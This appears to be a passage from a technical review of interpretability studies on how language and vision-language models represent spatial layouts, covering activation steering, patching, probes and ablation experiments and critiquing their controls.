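Most edits take one of three forms. Researchers can copy in an activation vector that they recorded while the model read a different prompt. They can add a vector v that stands for a property, such as being on the left, which they call steering. Or they can remove a property by deleting the part of the activation that lies along the property's direction d. If h is the original activation, μ its average over many prompts and α the strength of the edit, adding and removing work like this:

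```
adding:    h′ = h + α v
removing:  h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d        (d has length 1)
```

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (5, 2), with an average of μ = (3, 4), and the first number encodes how far east an object is, so d = (1, 0). Then (h − μ) · d = 2 and h′ = (3, 2). The activation now encodes the average east–west position, and its second number is unchanged.

A large enough change to a model's activations will disturb its answers whatever the direction of the change, so an edit needs a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how a model selects its output language, compares its edits with random vectors of the same length. The model's activations have 2,048 numbers each, so the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any chosen one is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, which makes the two almost perpendicular. The random vector therefore changes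 the activation by the same amount as the edit but barely changes the property being studied. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the same control for edits to a model's representation of where objects are in an image.

Even with a random control, it can be unclear what an edit changed. Suppose a prompt describes the small room, and an edit to the activations is meant to move the desk from the east wall to the west wall. The desk would then be on the left instead of the right for someone at the door facing north, and on the right instead of the left for someone at the window facing south. If the model's answers depend on a map, the edit should change both answers, in opposite directions, and leave its answers about the bed's position unchanged. If the edit only made the word "left" more likely, the model would get the door question right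 and the window question wrong.

An edit is most likely to merely promote a word when it is applied just before the model answers. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces this risk by editing activations only at the word that the model has to rate, so the edit can affect the answer only through later processing of that word. Edits also don't always carry over to new contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an experiment in which steering along one direction had opposite effects on the same questions in an empty prompt and after a long conversation. An edit that works on single sentences about a room might therefore fail in the middle of a long description.

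### Moving cities across the globe

In *More than Correlation* (December 2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues tried to provide the causal evidence missing from Gurnee and Tegmark's work, using two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used the probe to decide how to edit the activations. The probe's error for a city depends on the city's activation, so they could calculate which small change to the activation would reduce the error fastest. Many small changes of this kind move the city's decoded position towards its true one, and changes in the opposite direction move it away.

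The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and then edited activations in the middle of the model. The classifier became more accurate when the edits moved the cities' decoded positions towards their true locations, and less accurate when the edits moved them away. Random noise made no difference. When the researchers moved Tokyo's decoded position towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. This shows that later layers pass the edited information on, but not that GPT-Neo uses it, because the researchers had trained the classifier to extract it.

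Another test measured GPT-Neo's next-word predictions. After 80 steps of editing the activations at the last token of a city's name, the model had to complete a sentence stating that the city "is located in the country of". Steps towards the city's true position raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while steps away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so extra spatial information could hardly help, but losing that information sharply reduced accuracy.

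The editing method could also produce this imbalance. With a linear probe for one coordinate and a squared error, every step multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.9 for steps towards the truth, 80 steps leave about 0.0002 of the original error, and the activation almost stops changing. Steps away from the truth would multiply the error by 1.1, so 80 steps would make it about 2,000 times larger. Later layers would receive an activation unlike any they normally process, and the model's answers might collapse whether or not those answers depended on position. Adding random vectors of the same length as the edits would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues report random noise only for the classifier.

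The question used in the test is also a problem, because the answer was always a country. Barenholtz later showed that a probe for world coordinates in Llama-2 mostly distinguishes between countries. If GPT-Neo's probe did the same, an edit along its direction could change a feature for "Japan" without changing a position on any map inside the model. A better test would shift the model's representation of a city's location within its country, then ask the model whether that city is north of another city in the same country.

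### Steering towards "above" and "behind"

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered a model's answers about layouts that exist only in the prompt. They mainly used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They wrote sentences such as "The cup is above the table" with 61 objects and six relations, and fitted a probe for each relation. They compressed the six probe directions into three dimensions, then turned them back into full-length vectors. They asked the model in which direction the object lay, and added one of these vectors to the final token's activation just before it answered. They counted a success if the model named the spatial direction that the vector represented.

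| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 446 out of 600, or 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the spatial representation they found. However, they report no control with random vectors, and they made the edit where it could most easily raise a word's probability. The vectors came from sentences containing words like "above" and "left", so a vector for "above" might encode the word as much as the place. They also didn't check whether related answers changed. For instance, if the cup is now below the table, the table should be above the cup.

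The failure with "behind" is hard to reconcile with a single front–back axis. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is difficult to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but "behind" is a single word and did far worse. The geometry of the probes offers another explanation. If the two relations lay on one axis, their vectors should point in opposite directions. In the full activation space at layer 24, the vectors for "left" and "right" came within 15° of being opposite, but those for "in front" and "behind" were 84° away from it, which makes them nearly perpendicular and so almost unrelated. After compression to three dimensions, every pair came within about 12° of being opposite. The three-dimensional space therefore leaves out much of what distinguishes the relations in the model.

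An and colleagues found partial layouts in the middle layers of slightly larger models using probes. They also made causal interventions and found that this spatial information can influence answers, but that the information differs between kinds of task and has only a weak effect on the final prediction. Both studies therefore suggest that small models make some use of spatial information, but neither shows how a model combines two spatial facts to infer a third.

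### Swapping names in a family story

Qin and colleagues designed their experiments to answer that question, though mostly with relations other than spatial ones. Their 11 models came from three families (Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3) and had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They tested 14 relational settings:

| Kind of relation | Settings |
|---|---|
| Kinship | mothers and daughters; ancestors and descendants |
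| Ordering | age; exact age difference; height; speed; company rank; east–west; north–south; ahead–behind |
| Interaction | genes that activate or repress each other; neurons that excite or inhibit each other |
| Equivalence | equivalent or incompatible propositions; equal or unequal variables |

Three of the ordering settings concern places, such as a library east of a museum that is east of a station. But the places lie along a single line, and no setting involves two dimensions. Each prompt gave two facts about three things, and the models had to answer in one word without writing out any reasoning.

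The researchers call their edits mosaics. They recorded the model's activations for the two facts in a control prompt and in one or more donor prompts. They then replaced some of the control's vectors with the donors' at every layer, and held the mixture fixed while asking the model a question. The model computed the copied vectors itself, so they are less likely than a strong steering vector to be far outside its normal range. Each hypothesis also predicts a particular name or relation, which random disturbance would rarely produce.

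In the simplest mosaic, the control described Alice's daughter Beth and Beth's daughter Carol, and the donor described Daisy, Eve and Fiona in the same way. The researchers replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". The models then treated Alice as Eve's mother, whereas a model that stores a fact as a tag on a name should have carried over the tag "has mother Daisy". They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, even though the second sentence still had Beth's vectors in it. A model that stored only the order of the words could not have linked Carol to Eve, since "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol" gives Eve no daughter.

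The models therefore seem to store a structure of roles and attach names to them. Qin and colleagues proposed that the two simply add up:

```
vector(name, role) ≈ N(name) + R(role)
```

To test this, they took Daisy's vectors from two donor prompts, one where she was the grandmother and one where she was the granddaughter. Subtracting the grandmother vectors from the granddaughter vectors cancels N(Daisy) and leaves δ = R(granddaughter) − R(grandmother). Adding δ to Alice's vectors should turn N(Alice) + R(grandmother) into N(Alice) + R(granddaughter), and subtracting δ from Carol's vectors should change her role from granddaughter to grandmother. In most settings, the models answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles, although neither name had appeared in the donor prompts.

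A map needs something similar, because the code for a location shouldn't depend on what is there. But the exceptions were all in the ordering family, and Qin and colleagues give the three settings about places as examples. They suspect that the tokens after each name hold copies of the role, and that these copies conflicted with the edit because it left them unchanged. The evidence for this additive code is therefore weakest in the settings about places, which matter most for spatial maps.

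### Chained links or stored positions

A model that reads the two facts about Alice, Beth and Carol could store them as separate links and join them when it is asked a question, or it could work out each person's position in the family as it reads, much as an animal can keep track of its position with each step. Both methods give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so Qin and colleagues built a mosaic on which the two methods would give different answers.

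The control states that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. The donor states that Alice has a *mother* Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. If Alice is generation 0, every "daughter" adds one and every "mother" subtracts one, the positions are:

| Prompt | Alice | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Donor | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The researchers kept the control's vectors for "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth" and took the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from the donor. These words are the same in both prompts, so the donor's vectors for them can differ from the control's only in what the model computed from the earlier text. The researchers then asked the model how Carol was related to Alice.

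If the donor's vectors record only a link (Carol is Beth's daughter), the model has to look up Beth. In the control's part of the mosaic, Beth is Alice's daughter, so the model identifies Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If the vectors record a position (Carol is in generation 0), the model identifies her as Alice's sister.

The models generally answered in line with "granddaughter". This pattern held across settings and models, as long as the model could do the task. The models had mostly stored links and chained them when asked.

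The test is less decisive for places, however. Suppose the control puts the library east of the museum and the museum east of the station, and the donor puts the library west of the museum instead. The donor leaves open whether the library is east or west of the station. If the model stores positions, it should answer "Unknown" after the edit, but the models don't give that answer reliably even without an edit. The setting with exact age differences is a better stand-in for positions on a line. In that setting, the control makes Alice two years older than Carol and the donor makes them the same age. Qin and colleagues list no exception for it.

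The mosaic also leaves open the possibility that the model worked out Carol's position in advance, even if its answers match the control. The full stop after "Carol" kept its vectors from the control, and the model had computed these after reading both of the control's facts. It may have stored Carol's position in them. This is realistic because Qin and colleagues found that the tokens just after names hold information about roles.

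The clearest exceptions to chaining came from the family trees. With Gemma-3-27B, Qin and colleagues swapped the two prompts, so that Beth was Alice's mother and the inserted vectors came from the story in which Carol is Alice's granddaughter. On some questions, the model then gave the relation from the inserted story, as if it had read Carol's position directly. It also had trouble with the relation between Beth and Carol, even though both prompts state it in the same words. Stored positions would explain this, because Beth at −1 is three generations above Carol at 2 and so can't be her mother. But the model's answer to another question about the same mosaic was consistent with chained links. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the study, gave some answers that resembled reading stored positions even with the prompts in their original order.

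The activations of Llama-3.1-70B suggest that both kinds of information were present. They depended on both facts at the second "daughter", as a running position would, but mostly on the latest fact at "Carol", as a link would. Qin and colleagues don't know why a model relies on one kind for some questions and the other for others.

### A false memory that works in one direction

To identify Beth's mother, a model that stores roles has to look up Beth's role from her name, find her mother's role, and look up the name attached to that role. Qin and colleagues tested whether name-to-role and role-to-name lookups use different parts of the model's memory, the keys and values that attention reads.

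The researchers removed information about names by replacing keys or values with their averages over many prompts with different names. The models still answered well when name information remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but failed with the opposite arrangement. This fits the proposed order, since keys determine whether attention finds a match and values determine what it retrieves. On family-tree questions answered with a name, the researchers could remove name information from about 99% of Gemma-3-27B's keys and values before its performance dropped much.

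The researchers then replaced the few values that led from Alice's role back to her name with Daisy's. The model now answered "Daisy" when asked who Beth's mother was, but still answered "Beth" when asked who Alice's daughter was. No family tree fits both answers. If the model had been using a single drawing of the tree, replacing Alice's name would have changed the answers in both directions. It instead has separate lookups that normally agree. This result concerns how names attach to roles, so it doesn't settle whether the roles themselves are links or positions. The effect also depended on the question. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers edited keys instead of values, and the answers changed in both directions.

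This experiment also helps explain why switching off something a model can use sometimes has no effect. At some stages of the stripping, the model could answer the questions with either the keys and values the researchers had kept or the ones they had discarded. Removing one set would have changed little because the other was enough. Martorell's result with the grid game may have the same cause.

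### Grids learned from walks and from shortest paths

Some small models trained only on navigation do seem to work out positions in advance. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained versions of GPT-2 small, an old design with 124 million parameters, on walks through four-by-four grids. Every square had a random two-letter name, and the names changed with each grid, so that a model couldn't memorise a layout. A walk looked like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The researchers compared three models:

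- The random-walk model read walks of 120 steps and learned to predict every next direction and square.
- The shortest-path model read a walk that visited each of the 16 squares once, then had to write a shortest path between two squares.
- The hybrid model started as a copy of the shortest-path model, and the researchers trained it further on the same task with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the description of the grid.

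The main intervention tested up to which layer a model needs the direction words. The researchers set the activations of all past direction words to zero at the input to one layer at a time, leaving the names of the squares and the latest direction intact. If the model has already combined the moves into positions by that layer and stored them elsewhere, it should no longer need the words.

The random-walk model had to complete loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the next square is "aa" again. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, its accuracy was near zero when its activations were edited in the early layers, but 100% when they were edited at layer 8 or later. Probes recovered the squares' coordinates best around layer 8, along two almost perpendicular directions. In the shortest-path and hybrid models, accuracy rose only gradually with later edits, and both models depended on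 the direction words through all 12 layers.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the random-walk model builds a coordinate system that no longer needs the path, while the other two models keep retracing it. The first claim goes somewhat beyond the intervention, which shows only that the necessary information has left the direction words by layer 8. That information could have moved to the names of the squares, either as coordinates or as links such as "west of bb". The probe results favour coordinates, but the researchers never edited the coordinates. They could have shifted the model's activations for the current square one column east, along the direction the probe found, and checked whether the model then named the square next to its original answer. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because the random-walk model completed loops while the others wrote shortest paths.

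The models' behaviour supports the broader contrast. The random-walk model had never seen five-by-five grids in training, but it predicted valid next steps on them with 98.3% accuracy. The shortest-path model was perfect on its own task, but succeeded on only 3.6% of paths straight across a five-by-five grid. The hybrid model succeeded on 78% of those paths.

### Why training on random walks might produce coordinates

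One likely reason is that the 120-step walks revisit squares so often. With 16 squares, a walk can reach a new one at most 15 times, so at least 105 steps return to squares the text has already named. To predict those names, the model has to keep track of where it is, and training rewards it for doing so at nearly every step. The walks that described the grid to the shortest-path model never visited the same square twice.

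The models also differed in what they were trained to predict. The random-walk model was trained to predict the whole walk, while the other two were trained to predict only the path they had to write, which averaged about four squares. The hybrid model helps to separate this difference from repetition, because it read random walks but still depended on the direction words. Reading random walks was therefore not enough, and having to predict them may be what matters. But the hybrid also started from a model that already had a working method, and the researchers used a learning rate ten times lower than for the other two. It might have kept the old method because small adjustments were enough.

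Work on a real street network gives some support to the role of random walks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained transformers on shortest paths, noisy shortest paths and random walks through Manhattan, and reconstructed the street map implied by each model's routes. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the most accurate of these models, which had learned from random walks and made legal turns 99% of the time. The model contained a very accurate map of Manhattan, and targeted interventions showed that it used the map to navigate. The map alone did not explain how well the model navigated, because a model also needs procedures for working out where it is and choosing a turn.

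This might also explain why Qin and colleagues' models mostly chained links. Ordinary text seldom lists a hundred moves around the same 16 places, so working out positions in advance is less useful for predicting it. Qin and colleagues' two-fact prompts might also be too short to bring out coordinates in a language model that could compute them. Even the random-walk model relied on a simple rule, reversing the last move, when it had seen only two or three steps. Its accuracy fell to 71% at about 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30, which Baumgartner and colleagues interpret as a switch from the rule to the map.

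### Whether a graph of links is a map

Some researchers already use "map" to mean a graph, a set of points joined by links. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) extracts a graph, which it calls a cognitive map, from a modified transformer trained on random walks through two-dimensional rooms. The method does not assume Euclidean geometry. A standard algorithm, run outside the transformer, could use the graph to find an optimal route almost every time. This shows that the graph was good enough for planning, but not that the transformer could plan with it.

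Whether a graph can do the work of a spatial map depends on what its links record. Suppose a model knows that the bed in the small room is two metres west and two metres north of the door, and that the desk is two metres east and three metres north of the door. To get from the bed to the desk, it can reverse the first link and add the second:

```
(2 east, 2 south) + (2 east, 3 north) = 4 east, 1 north
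```

This gives the direction and length of the direct path, although nobody stated them and the model stored no coordinates. If the links record only which things are next to each other, the model can find a route from the bed to the desk through the door, but not the shortcut. A graph with directions and distances can therefore count as a spatial map if the model can chain its links correctly, while a graph of neighbours is closer to knowledge of routes. Qin and colleagues showed chaining over two links and never in two dimensions, so their results don't establish that language models have spatial maps of this kind.

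The two forms of storage should also lead to different errors. A model that chains links needs more steps to relate objects that are many links apart, so its accuracy should fall as the number of links grows, even when the objects are physically close. A model with coordinates can compare any two positions directly once it has worked them out, so the number of links should matter much less. Coordinates also keep answers about different pairs consistent because each object has a single position, whereas separate links can contradict one another. For example, the links from A to B, B to C and C to D might not add up to the stored link from A to D.

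## Finding object positions inside vision-language models

A researcher can probe a language model for a city's position using the activation at the last token of the city's name. An object in an image has no such token. A chair might cover 40 image patches, some of which also show the floor or the wall behind it. To find the chair's position, a researcher has to decide which patches belong to it and how to combine their activations, or else use the activation at the word "chair" in the question.

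Position in the picture also differs from position in the room. Suppose a camera at the door of the small room faces north, and a chair stands at (3, 1.5). The chair is 1.5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, and the desk is 3 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. Both are 34° to the right of the camera's line of sight, so they appear in the same column of the picture, although they are 1.8 metres apart. For a camera at the window facing south, the chair is 22° to the left and the desk is 63° to the left. The patch positions given to the vision encoder are therefore enough to determine an object's column in the picture, but not its place in the room.

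Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* that the VLMs of the time struggled even with relations between two objects, such as "under" and "behind". Judging depth can't be the whole problem, since "under" is usually visible in the picture. The model also has to connect each word in the question to the right image patches.

### Positions attached to words

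In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Raphi Kang and colleagues traced how information about an object's position moves through a model. They ran the model on a photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question about left and right, and copied some activations at a given layer from the mirrored run into the original run. Copying the activations of the image patches changed the answer in early layers but not in later ones, while copying those of the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Copying only the activations of the words that named the objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. Position information therefore seems to move from the patches to the object's word, and then to the rest of the text.

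The researchers call the position information at the object's word a spatial ID. They extracted these IDs in four steps.

1. They pasted an object, such as a mug, into each cell of a four-by-four grid over natural backgrounds, asked "Is there a mug?", and recorded the activation at "mug".
2. They averaged the 16 activations, which keeps what the mug's activations have in common wherever the mug is.
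3. They subtracted this average from each activation, which leaves the part that depends on position.
4. They repeated this for many objects and averaged the results for each cell.

If a(o, i, j) is the activation for object o in cell (i, j), the calculation is

```
ID(i, j) = average over o of [ a(o, i, j) − average over all cells of a(o) ]
```

For example, suppose "mug" has the activation (7, 2) when the mug is on the left and (9, 2) when it is on the right, while "shoe" has (1, 5) and (3, 5). The averages are (8, 2) for the mug and (2, 5) for the shoe. Subtracting them leaves the same code for both objects, (−1, 0) for left and (1, 0) for right. In real models the match is approximate, but in the middle layers the 16 IDs fell into a rough grid, with the word "left" closer to the IDs from the left side.

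To test whether models use the IDs, the researchers edited the representation of the object's word while 11 VLMs answered questions about photographs. They added the ID for one side of the picture and subtracted the ID for the other. In the median model, this reversed which of two opposite answers was more likely in about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. Moving an object's ID also changed answers about whether it was near another object or between two others, which an edit that only made the word "left" more likely would not do.

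The size of the edits is a reason for some caution. Kang and colleagues say an added ID is five times as long as the activation it changes, but they also say the edit roughly preserves the activation's length, and these statements can't both be right. If the edits were that large, they would push activations well outside their normal range, which might explain why even random vectors reversed nearly 30% of answers.

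Other results that don't rely on large edits also support the idea that models use these IDs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, wrong answers tended to occur when the IDs put the objects in the wrong order, so the later layers seem to have used the incorrect IDs. The researchers also trained Qwen2-VL-2B on synthetic images, with and without an extra reward for correct IDs. After 3,200 steps, the model trained with the extra reward answered 91% of questions about photographs correctly, compared with 85% for the model trained without it.

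But the IDs mostly give positions in the picture. In a simplified derivation, this happens because attention from the word "mug" to the mug's patch copies the patch's position code along with the image content. A linear function of the encoder's position codes accounted for roughly 85% or more of the variation in the IDs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, IDs that differed only in height also changed answers about which object was in front. (The paper is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "in front" or "behind".) Height can be a clue to depth, since a camera at eye level shows distant parts of the floor higher in the picture, but it fails for a lamp hanging close to the camera.

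### Two routes for the order of objects

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of a VLM produces this kind of information. Binding means linking an object to its properties and its place. In the simplest task, an image shows three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of another square.

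The researchers first tested what the model computes before it outputs a colour. Suppose the answer for the original image is red, the colour of its leftmost square, and its third square is blue. For a second image with a different question, the answer is black, the colour of its third square. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer stayed red when they copied at layers 0 to 19, changed to blue at layers 20 to 22, and changed to black at later layers. The model therefore identifies "the third square" before it retrieves a colour. This resembles Qin and colleagues' family-story experiments, in which models stored roles separately from names.

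The vision encoder's output already contains the order of the squares, and the language model then builds a second version at the patches that show the objects. Experiments on five VLMs from three families indicated that the encoder's version matters more. The language model's version helps mainly when the researchers weaken or remove the encoder's version.

Cui and colleagues also trained probes to tell, from the encoder's representation of a patch on an object, whether that object was first, second or third. When they applied the probes to the background, the predictions formed strips lined up with the objects. They take this to mean that background patches encode the order of nearby objects. For the synthetic images there is a simpler explanation, because the three objects always stood in the same places. An object's order therefore always matched its horizontal position, and a probe that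 had learned only a patch's column would produce the same strips.

The strongest evidence that models use the encoder's information comes from experiments with photographs. When the researchers amplified this information across all image patches, models corrected up to 55% of the answers they had got wrong. However, the models had only two opposite answers to choose from, so any disturbance that flips a wrong answer also corrects it. Random vectors flipped 29.5% of answers in the spatial-ID experiments, so a rate around that level is a better baseline for the 55% than zero.

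### Separating where an object is from what it is

Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, looked for objects' positions in the room rather than in the image. They generated 1,000 scenes of simple coloured shapes and rendered each as a video from a moving camera. The main text gives 6 to 12 objects per scene, while the appendix gives 3 to 8 as the default. They studied two open-weight VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

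To get one activation per object, they averaged over the patches that showed it. If c is the fraction of a patch that the object covers and h is the patch's activation, then

```
object activation = Σ c h / Σ c        (only patches with c above a threshold)
```

If a red cube fills one patch, half of a second and 5% of a third, and the threshold is 10%, the third patch is excluded. The first patch then gets two thirds of the weight in the average and the second gets one third. Wang and Gao repeated this for each time step of the video and averaged the results.

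They then fitted probes to these activations. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wang and Gao could identify an object's shape every time and its colour 51% of the time, where guessing among eight colours would give 12.5%. Position was much harder to decode. R² was −0.09 for the horizontal coordinate x, which is worse than guessing the average, and 0.28 for z. (A chart in the main text gives x as 0.09, which is also close to nothing.)

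Neither x nor z is a fair test of whether a model has a map. In the scene files, z is height, and every object rests on the floor, so z depends only on the object's size. The probe for z may therefore have detected only size. The x axis is set by the program that generated the scenes. If the camera's starting angle varies from scene to scene, nothing in the video shows which way that axis points. A probe for x would then fail even on a model that represented the layout perfectly relative to the first frame, much as a probe for black and white discs partly failed on Othello-GPT.

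A comparison of distances avoids this problem, because the distance between two objects is the same whatever the axes. Wang and Gao measured whether objects closer together in the room had more similar activations. In the raw activations the correlation was only 0.01, but colour and shape might have been hiding the layout. They therefore assumed that an object's activation is a sum:

```
activation = identity (colour and shape) + position + noise
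```

Objects appeared at random places, so averaging the activations for all red cubes across scenes should cancel the differences in position and leave the identity of a red cube. Eight colours and three shapes give 24 such averages, which differ along at most 23 directions. Wang and Gao removed all 23 from every activation, using the kind of projection used to delete a single property. Colour could then be decoded only 13% of the time, about chance, and the correlation with closeness in the room rose to 0.61.

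This is the study's best evidence that the models represent the layout of a room. It still needs to be compared with distance in the image, because objects that are close together in a room are usually close together in the image too. Averaging over a moving camera weakens that link but doesn't remove it.

### Dirichlet energy, with three objects

Wang and Gao also scored layouts by their Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring objects have similar activations:

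```
E = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²        wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2τ²)
```

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between objects i and j in the room, and hᵢ is the activation of object i with its identity removed. The weight wᵢⱼ is close to 1 for nearby pairs and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant τ sets what counts as near, and the ½ corrects for counting every pair twice.

Suppose three objects A, B and C stand in a line at 0, 1 and 3 metres, and each activation is a single number. Wang and Gao's training code sets τ to half the median distance, so τ is 1 here. A model that places the objects correctly has activations of 0, 1 and 3, while a model that swaps B and C has activations of 0, 3 and 1.

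| Pair | Distance | Weight | Squared difference, correct | Squared difference, B and C confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.607 | 1 | 9 |
| B–C | 2 | 0.135 | 4 | 4 |
| A–C | 3 | 0.011 | 9 | 1 |
| **Energy** | | | **1.25** | **6.01** |

The energy also depends on the scale of the activations, and it would be zero if they were all identical. Wang and Gao therefore divided it by the average energy after shuffling the activations among the objects. In the example, the six possible assignments average 3.51, so the correct layout has a ratio of 1.25 / 3.51, or 0.36. A ratio of 1 would be no better than chance. In the VLMs they measured, the ratio was lowest in the middle layers but stayed above roughly 0.88. Real activations contain a lot besides position, so we shouldn't expect a ratio as low as 0.36, but the models had only a slight tendency to represent neighbouring objects similarly.

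Wang and Gao prove that, under certain constraints, the representation with the least energy has axes that approach the room's coordinates. But the proof requires a very large number of objects spread evenly through a cube, and these scenes had only a handful of objects on a floor. The proof also describes an ideal representation and doesn't show that a VLM has one. Low energy alone doesn't guarantee a map of the room, because a mirror image of the room has exactly the same energy.

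### Whether the models use this layout

Wang and Gao ran three tests relevant to whether models use the object positions found inside them. In the first, they swapped either the colours or the positions of the objects in 50 scenes and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions again.

| Question | Answers changed by swapping colours | Answers changed by swapping positions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | 41.0% | 48.6% |
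| Is one object left of, right of, in front of or behind another? | 3.5% | 7.3% |

They conclude from the first row that the model relies on colour instead of position, since a model with a map should never change its answer when only colours move. But the questions kept their wording instead of following the objects, so after a swap "the magenta cube" could be a different cube or not exist at all, and even a model with a perfect map would change many of its answers. The second row is more informative, because swapping positions should reverse many of the yes-or-no answers. It changed only 7.3% of them, so the model was probably giving much the same answers whatever the layout.

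In the second test, Wang and Gao added a vector to an object's patches at layer 12, in the direction that a probe associated with x. The probe's estimate of the object's position moved the right way in 54 of 60 trials, against 29 of 60 for a control vector. This result was close to guaranteed, because they had chosen a first vector that would move the probe's estimate and a control vector that the probe could not detect. The paper's abstract describes this part of the activations as controlling the model's spatial outputs, but the appendix shows that they measured only the probe's estimate and not the model's answers. The test therefore doesn't show whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses the position when it answers.

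In the third test, Wang and Gao trained the models towards the desired geometry by penalizing Dirichlet energy. They fine-tuned both models for 500 steps on the synthetic scenes, with and without the penalty, and tested them on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of real rooms. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.6% overall instead of 29.3%, and InternVL3-8B scored 42.4% instead of 36.7%. The biggest improvement they report was on easy questions about relative direction, where Qwen's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 60.0%. The answer to those questions is either left or right, so guessing would score about 50%.

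A similar penalty based on distances in the picture gave no improvement (28.7%). This suggests that the gain came from the layout of the room itself, and it is the best sign that these models can use such a layout once training strengthens it. The size of the gain is less certain, because Qwen scored 35.6% with a penalty weight of 3 but only 29.5% with 0.3 and 28.6% with 9. The appendix gives 0.3 as the weight used for the main Qwen results, which doesn't fit those figures.

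### A direction shared by images and spatial text

Training on images might also change how a model reasons about space without an image. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deleting one direction from the activations of several multimodal models while the models answered text-only questions.

They found the direction by comparing words with images. For Qwen3-VL, they gave the model sequences that contained both text and an image. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the text tokens, averaged those at the image tokens, and took the difference:

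```
v  = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖
```

The division gives v a length of 1. The images were random pixels, but photographs gave almost the same direction at the layers that mattered. The calculation used no information about where objects were.

The researchers then removed the direction from the early layers of two Qwen3-VL models. Each task below had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Perspective taking here means the spatial skill of working out where things lie from an imagined position.

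| Text-only task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective taking, easy | 8B | 59.3% | 27.3% |
| Perspective taking, hard | 8B | 68.7% | 26.0% |
| Perspective taking, easy | 32B | 54% | 32% |
| Perspective taking, hard | 32B | 62% | 36% |
| Mental rotation, easy | 32B | 78% | 23% |
| Mental rotation, hard | 32B | 61% | 15% |
| Recalling colours and materials | 8B | 100% | 96% |
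| Recalling colours and materials | 32B | 100% | 29% |

Perspective-taking scores fell by 22 to 43 points, including on questions from an existing benchmark, and scores on the easier mental-rotation task fell by 55. Removing random directions changed perspective-taking scores by at most 4 points. It lowered mental-rotation scores by 7.2 points on average, though one random direction lowered them by 18. The perspective-taking result is more reliable because the models still completed about 99% of their answers. On mental rotation, the share of completed answers fell from 77% to 40%, so part of the 55-point loss came from unfinished answers.

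Random directions are also a weaker control here than when researchers add vectors, because removing a direction changes an activation only by the amount that lies along it. If an activation of length 100 has a component of 30 along the text–image direction, removing that direction changes the activation by 30. Removing a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically change it by less than 2. Zhang and colleagues matched the amount removed in another model, Chameleon-7B. Removing the text–image direction lowered the score on a spatial task by 15.2 points more than on a logic task, while removing the matched directions produced no such difference. But Chameleon-7B couldn't do perspective taking or mental rotation even before the removal, so this control covers only navigation described in text.

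The direction isn't purely spatial either. In the 32B model, removing it destroyed most of the ability to recall colours and materials from a description without spatial relations. In the 8B model, removing the direction cut accuracy from 96% to 44% at following 12 changes to objects' colours. Text navigation, which ought to depend on a layout, hardly changed in the 8B model. In the 32B model, it got worse in one set-up and 39 points better in another. A direction that helps the model keep track of described scenes in general would fit these results better than one that carries a map.

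It is also uncertain how much of this comes from training on images. Removing a matching direction from text-only Qwen models also hurt performance on spatial tasks, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual training strengthened something the text-only models in this family already had. For Chameleon-7B, they conclude that visual training created it, because removing the same direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B had almost no effect. That inference assumes a direction represents the same thing in both models, but in their other tests directions mostly failed to transfer between model families.

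### The four tests applied to images

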